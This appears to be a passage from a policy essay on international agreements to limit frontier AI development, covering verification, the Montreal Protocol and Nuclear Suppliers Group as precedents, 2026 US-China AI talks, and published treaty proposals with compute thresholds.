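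Members must also be able to detect breaches. Suppose a state would gain 3 by secretly exceeding a limit and would lose 10 in trade and chips if the others found out. It will comply only if it thinks the chance of being caught is above 30 per cent. A company cannot sell a model to the public in secret, so limits on release are fairly easy to check. Satellites can find a data centre that uses hundreds of megawatts, but they cannot show whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. A developer can also use a finished model internally without telling anyone.

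Counting chips is one alternative, but governments do it poorly. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Such a wide range suggests that little was known about the true number. Countries that chips pass through, such as Malaysia and Singapore, could improve the count by checking shipments and sharing their records. If an exclusivity demand drove such a country into the other camp, the agreement would lose some of its best evidence.

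### Benefits, outsiders and departures

Members could reserve advanced chips, cloud services or access to the best models for one another as a club benefit. Outsiders have more reason to join if every important supplier belongs, because they then have nowhere else to buy, and less if a rival coalition sells similar products without conditions. A benefit that persuades small states to join may do little to persuade the United States and China, which have their own chip designers and AI companies.

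Outsiders can undercut an agreement even if every member complies. Suppose the members hold back a model for a year because it could help someone make a biological weapon. If a company elsewhere publishes an open-weight model with the same ability after four months, the delay has protected the public for only four months, and nobody can recall the copies. China and the United States both have reasons to resist a rule on open-weight releases, since Chinese companies publish many of the leading open-weight models and the American AI Action Plan encourages such models. A coalition could ask its members to test a model for specific dangers before publishing the weights, which would leave most releases unaffected, but one outsider willing to publish any model would still defeat the rule.

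The economist Jack Hirshleifer called cases like this "weakest-link" problems in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), because everyone's protection depends on the least careful participant. They differ from the restraint model used so far. Suppose ten states each get 20 from protection, but only if all ten restrain themselves at a cost of 5 each. A state that stops saves 5 and loses 20, so none has a reason to cheat. But if one state values protection at only 4, it will leave, and the other nine will then have no reason to continue. Those nine would lose a net 15 each, or 135 together, and could keep the tenth state in by paying it a little over 1.

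When an agreement needs every member, as in the three-state agreement modelled earlier, the threat of collapse keeps members from leaving, but an opponent has to win over only one of them to end it. An agreement with several chip suppliers and several testing institutes can survive the loss of one, so recruiting more than it needs makes it harder to split. No other member could replace the United States or China in a limit on frontier models, so either could end it by leaving.

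### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol dealt with most of these problems. It limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had warned of the damage in 1974, and British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the protocol in September 1987 and promised to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

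The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after at least 11 parties had ratified it, and those parties had to account for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the ozone-depleting substances it controlled. Small users therefore could not bring it into force without large ones. It took effect on 1 January 1989.

The Montreal Protocol's members agreed to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. They stopped buying CFCs from non-members in 1990 and selling to them in 1993. They also agreed to ban imports of some products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by showing that it kept to the same limits. The rules took away much of what an outsider could gain by attracting CFC factories from member countries, and they made membership more valuable as more countries joined.

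China and India still refused to join. They used little CFC per person but planned to supply refrigerators to more than a third of the world's population, and they did not want to pay Western companies for patented substitutes. Developing countries with low consumption already had ten extra years to comply. At a London meeting in June 1990, the members added a fund to pay the extra cost of switching. It began with $160 million for three years and would grow by $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich and developing countries had equal numbers of seats on the fund's committee, and decisions required a majority of each group.

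Every UN member had ratified the Montreal Protocol by 2009, and countries have since phased out nearly 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances it controls. Scholars disagree about how much the treaty's design contributed. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Scott Barrett argues that the trade restrictions were central, because they made staying out costly and members were willing to enforce them. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler are more sceptical. In *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* (1997), they found that many countries had cut their emissions by 1989 further than the protocol then required, which suggests that it partly reflected what governments were already willing to do. Their data end before governments agreed to a full phase-out and a fund to help developing countries comply, so the finding does not explain why China and India joined.

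The CFC problem was also unusually favourable to agreement. American officials estimated that the health benefits of cutting CFCs exceeded the costs many times over, even if the United States acted alone. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes. Developers of frontier models have no safer substitute that would earn them similar profits.

Compliance with the Montreal Protocol was good but not perfect. Russia and several of its neighbours missed their deadlines in the 1990s. The other members agreed on a new timetable, restricted Russia's exports and helped pay to close its factories. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers,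 and emissions had fallen sharply by 2019. Air sampling took about five years to expose this cheating, which no government had reported, and AI training leaves no comparable trace in the air for monitors to detect.

### India's exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group

The Nuclear Suppliers Group was more vulnerable to a powerful member that wanted an exception. Exporting countries formed it after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The group agrees on common rules for nuclear exports, which each government applies through its own laws. In 1992 the members decided that a country without recognised nuclear-weapon status could buy reactors and fuel only if it opened all its nuclear facilities to international inspectors. India kept its weapons plants closed to inspectors, so it could buy almost nothing.

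In July 2005 President George W. Bush promised the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, that he would try to change this. His administration wanted India as a partner in Asia, where China's power was growing. It also argued that partial inspection was better than none. India agreed to open 14 of its 22 reactors to inspection, though six were already being inspected, and to continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests.

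The group had 45 members and decided by consensus, so any member could block the exemption. At a meeting in August 2008, governments proposed more than 50 amendments and failed to agree. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the resistance. They wanted a regular review, an end to trade if India tested another weapon, and a ban on selling India equipment for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium.

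American officials then lobbied the objectors' governments one by one, with telephone calls from Bush and Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice. India's foreign minister publicly repeated the promise not to test. The Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland gave way first. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out until the last night, and China also raised late objections. On 6 September the group approved the exemption without most of the conditions. If India tested, members would meet and consult, and each would decide what to do about its own exports.

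A veto protected the six states only while they used it together. Each time one gave way, those still objecting faced more of the blame for obstructing the United States and India, and a small state had little to gain from being the last to object. The United States changed the rule without having to force any state out of the group.

The effects are still disputed. Critics said that imported fuel would free India's own uranium for weapons, and that other suppliers would demand exceptions for their friends. China announced in 2010 that it would build two more reactors in Pakistan, which, like India, keeps its weapons plants closed to inspectors. But China had supplied Pakistan before joining the group in 2004 and claimed that an older agreement covered the new reactors, so it might have built them anyway. Defenders can point out that India has not tested a weapon since receiving its exception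 and that inspectors now visit more of its reactors. The group also tightened its rules on enrichment technology in 2011 and gained three members. China has blocked India's own application to join since 2016, on the grounds that India has not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

| Condition | Montreal Protocol | Nuclear Suppliers Group |
|---|---|---|
| Main producers inside | Yes, by 1992 | Yes, once China joined in 2004 |
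| Breaches detectable | Yes, but sometimes after years | Reactors are hard to hide; small parts and designs are not |
| Club benefit | Trade, and money for poorer members | A say over the rules |
| Outsiders able to undercut it | Much less after the trade restrictions | Occasionally, as when a Pakistani network sold enrichment technology |
| Departure of one member fatal | No | No, though one member can block a decision |

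The Montreal Protocol gave extra time to every developing country whose consumption of ozone-depleting substances was below a fixed level, and it set this rule before the treaty took effect. The Nuclear Suppliers Group instead made an exception for one country, India, at the request of the United States, its most powerful member. In a frontier AI agreement, Washington might seek an exemption for a close ally's data centres, and Beijing might do the same for a partner. A published criterion for exceptions would make it harder for a government to win one by isolating the last few objectors.

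### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The United States and China, the two powers whose membership matters most, have so far agreed mainly to hold talks. They held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls that meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two governments before their new dialogue, and notes that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

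Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart talks on AI. An adviser quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* expected the first session to settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side. The two teams held talks just before Xi's visit to Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

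After the visit, which ended on 25 September, each government published its own list of results. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American passage from a White House fact sheet. It establishes a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and adds that the two countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese passage, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), is almost identical but uses "AI" throughout. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that a Chinese spokesperson said Beijing respected the American wording, but this falls short of adopting it. In the Chinese list, the two militaries also promise to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

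Neither passage on AI defines an incident or contains a test or limit. Trump said the United States would not slow down and, because it was ahead, was "not looking to open it up" to China, according to CBS News.

The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November added statements by officials but no new joint text on AI.

| Subject | Where it comes from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI | Both governments' September lists | Agreed |
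| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments' September lists | Agreed, still to be set up |
| Exchange of methods for testing models before release | Bessent, 10 November | An American expectation |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump, in a television interview | An oral claim, undefined |
| AI always under human control | Xi, in China's account of the meeting | A Chinese appeal to both sides |
| Human involvement in major military action | Bessent, in a television interview | An oral claim, in no published text |

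Trump told NBC in an interview that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but that they had not discussed what the minimum was, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention guardrails or military AI. It says Xi called for more coordination on safety risks.

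Bessent described the military understanding to CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports him saying that both presidents agreed AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in the written statements released after the talks. By 28 November neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). China has not published a denial, and Bessent's claim is close to what Xi affirmed in Lima and has said in general terms since. But nobody could hold Beijing to the promise, because only an American official has described it.

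The pledge would be hard to verify. The satellites used to count missiles cannot show whether an officer weighed a computer's recommendation or approved it in two seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure unless governments define which decisions humans must make. He also said that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries, so the pledge would require it to give up some of that speed.

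There is no public evidence that the incident channel operates. On 10 November, Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to set up, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that a week later, public statements did not identify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Neither government is known to have announced the channel's opening since Shenzhen, and it is unclear whether officials held the November session of the dialogue separately from the presidents' meeting. A named office on each side or a joint exercise would be better evidence than another summit statement.

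The channel could be useful without much trust. A text from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that a government could mistake a cyber incident caused by AI for a deliberate attack. Both states would lose from that mistake, so each has a reason to send a warning and to believe one. An American participant in long-running unofficial talks similarly says in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) that the talks rest on mutual interest, not trust. But a state that had launched a deliberate attack could call it an accident, so the receiving side would want some technical evidence with the warning. Trump's reluctance to share information may make that difficult.

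### Do rival blocs help or hinder a deal?

Competition for partners could make a bilateral deal harder. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that two Chinese ministries objected. Washington uses such controls to keep its lead, but a promise of chips is also one of the few club benefits that might persuade China to accept limits. Each side's partners can also add their own demands. If either power told its supporters that the other's rules were a plot to dominate them, recommending the same rules later would be awkward.

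Beijing may also make AI talks depend on its wider relationship with Washington. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that China treated the 2024 dialogue as a way to stabilise relations, somewhat like earlier climate talks, while Washington treated it as specialised risk management. China suspended climate talks with the United States in August 2022 after the Speaker of the House visited Taiwan, and suspended arms control talks in July 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan. A dispute over chips could interrupt the AI dialogue in the same way.

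The opposite view is that two organised blocs need only one bargain. In the restraint model, two blocs of five states would both restrain themselves if each bloc acted as a single player. Each bloc would give up 25 and its own members would gain 50, whatever the other bloc did. But a single state would still gain by leaving its bloc, so the result depends on leaders who can keep their members from leaving.

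Europe had such blocs in November 1990, when 16 members of NATO and six of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe after about 20 months of negotiation. The treaty allowed each group 20,000 tanks and let its members divide the total among themselves, so the 22 governments did not all have to agree on a limit for each country.

The same two alliances had negotiated about troops in central Europe from 1973 to 1989 without reaching an agreement. Organisation alone was evidently not enough, and the change in Soviet policy under Mikhail Gorbachev probably mattered more. The treaty became harder to run after the Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, because the successor states of the Soviet Union had to divide its share and some former Pact members later joined NATO. Russia stopped applying the treaty in 2007 and left it in 2023.

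Today's AI groupings don't have enough control over their members for the optimistic view to hold. WAICO's members have not authorised China to negotiate for them, Pax Silica's members keep their own policies, and Kazakhstan belongs to both. For the next few years, the harmful effects of rivalry therefore seem more likely than the benefits of organised blocs, at least for agreements on limits. Rivalry is less likely to disrupt talks about incidents, because the US and Chinese governments can exchange warnings without consulting anyone else. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, argues for this kind of practical cooperation alongside competition.

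### Published designs for an agreement

Researchers and governments have proposed much stronger agreements than the two powers have discussed.

| Proposal | Members | Main rule | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) | States that host advanced AI development | Audits above a threshold of computing power | Safety institutes could pause a project |
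| *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) | The United States and China first | Caps on training and on operating speed | Liability, and controls built into chips |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) | A coalition led by the United States and China, open to others | A low limit on training, and limits on some research | Chip controls and sanctions, with force as a last resort |
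| *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (Amadori and colleagues, 2025) | Middle powers first, great powers later | No development of superintelligence | Trade restrictions that tighten as members join |
| Singapore's proposal at the UN (2026) | All UN members | Comparable tests and quick incident reports | None specified so far |

Scher and colleagues give the most detailed rules. No member could train a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, and the coalition would monitor training runs above 10²². Owners would have to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s and let monitors check it. An unregistered group could not reach the training limit quickly, because 16 H100s running at about 40 per cent of their nominal speed would take roughly five years to perform 10²⁴ calculations.

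The main technical objection is that computing power is a poor measure of danger. Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that its relationship to risk is uncertain and changes quickly. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. GPT-4, released in 2023, probably took about 20 times the proposed limit. At that rate, just under three years of progress would let a developer match it within the limit. This is why Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into more efficient methods. But a few people doing theoretical research are much harder to detect than a data centre, and governments would have to police ordinary scientific work.

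A coalition's threat of force might plausibly deter a small state from building a secret data centre, but the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. If one of them broke the agreement, an attack on its data centres could start a war worse than the danger it was meant to prevent. Both sides would know this, which would make the threat less credible. Scher and colleagues treat force as a last resort, and supporters of their plan can answer that a risk of human extinction would make even dangerous threats credible. That answer works only for governments that already believe the risk is real, and the Trump administration does not appear to be one of them.

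Under the middle-power design, countries would form an agreement without waiting for Washington and Beijing. Members would restrict trade with states that refused to join, and the pressure on those states would grow with the membership. But the early members would lose the most. A European or Asian government that cut trade with the United States could suffer far more harm than it caused, and Washington could offer a tariff exemption to the first country that left. Six Latin American governments left a farm-trade coalition in 2003 when much less was at stake. The agreement would be more likely to hold if members' duties began only after countries with a minimum share of world trade or chip production had joined, just as the Montreal Protocol's limits took effect only after the main consumers of CFCs had joined.

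Audits by safety institutes would interfere less with research and trade, but someone would have to decide that a risk is unacceptable. Chinese officials would doubt the American institute's independence if it alone could pause American companies, and Congress would probably object to giving a foreign institute that power. Chips with built-in controls might make some limits easier to verify without inspectors reading a company's code, but both sides would have to trust the chips' designer, and the many chips already in use would lack the controls.

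Some opponents reject the aim itself. The American administration argues that strict limits would sacrifice economic growth and military advantage. A Chinese official could object that a freeze would lock in the American lead, and a developing country could object that it would lock in the lead of both powers. Proposals that allow existing models and share their benefits partly address this objection, but they do not give a late starter the right to build what the leaders already have.

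Governments have previously used framework conventions like the one Singapore proposed, with mixed results. For ozone, the Vienna Convention of 1985 required research and cooperation but no cuts in CFCs, and the Montreal Protocol followed 30 months later. For climate change, a framework convention in 1992 led to the Kyoto Protocol in 1997. The United States never ratified Kyoto, and Canada withdrew in 2011 rather than face the consequences of missing its target.
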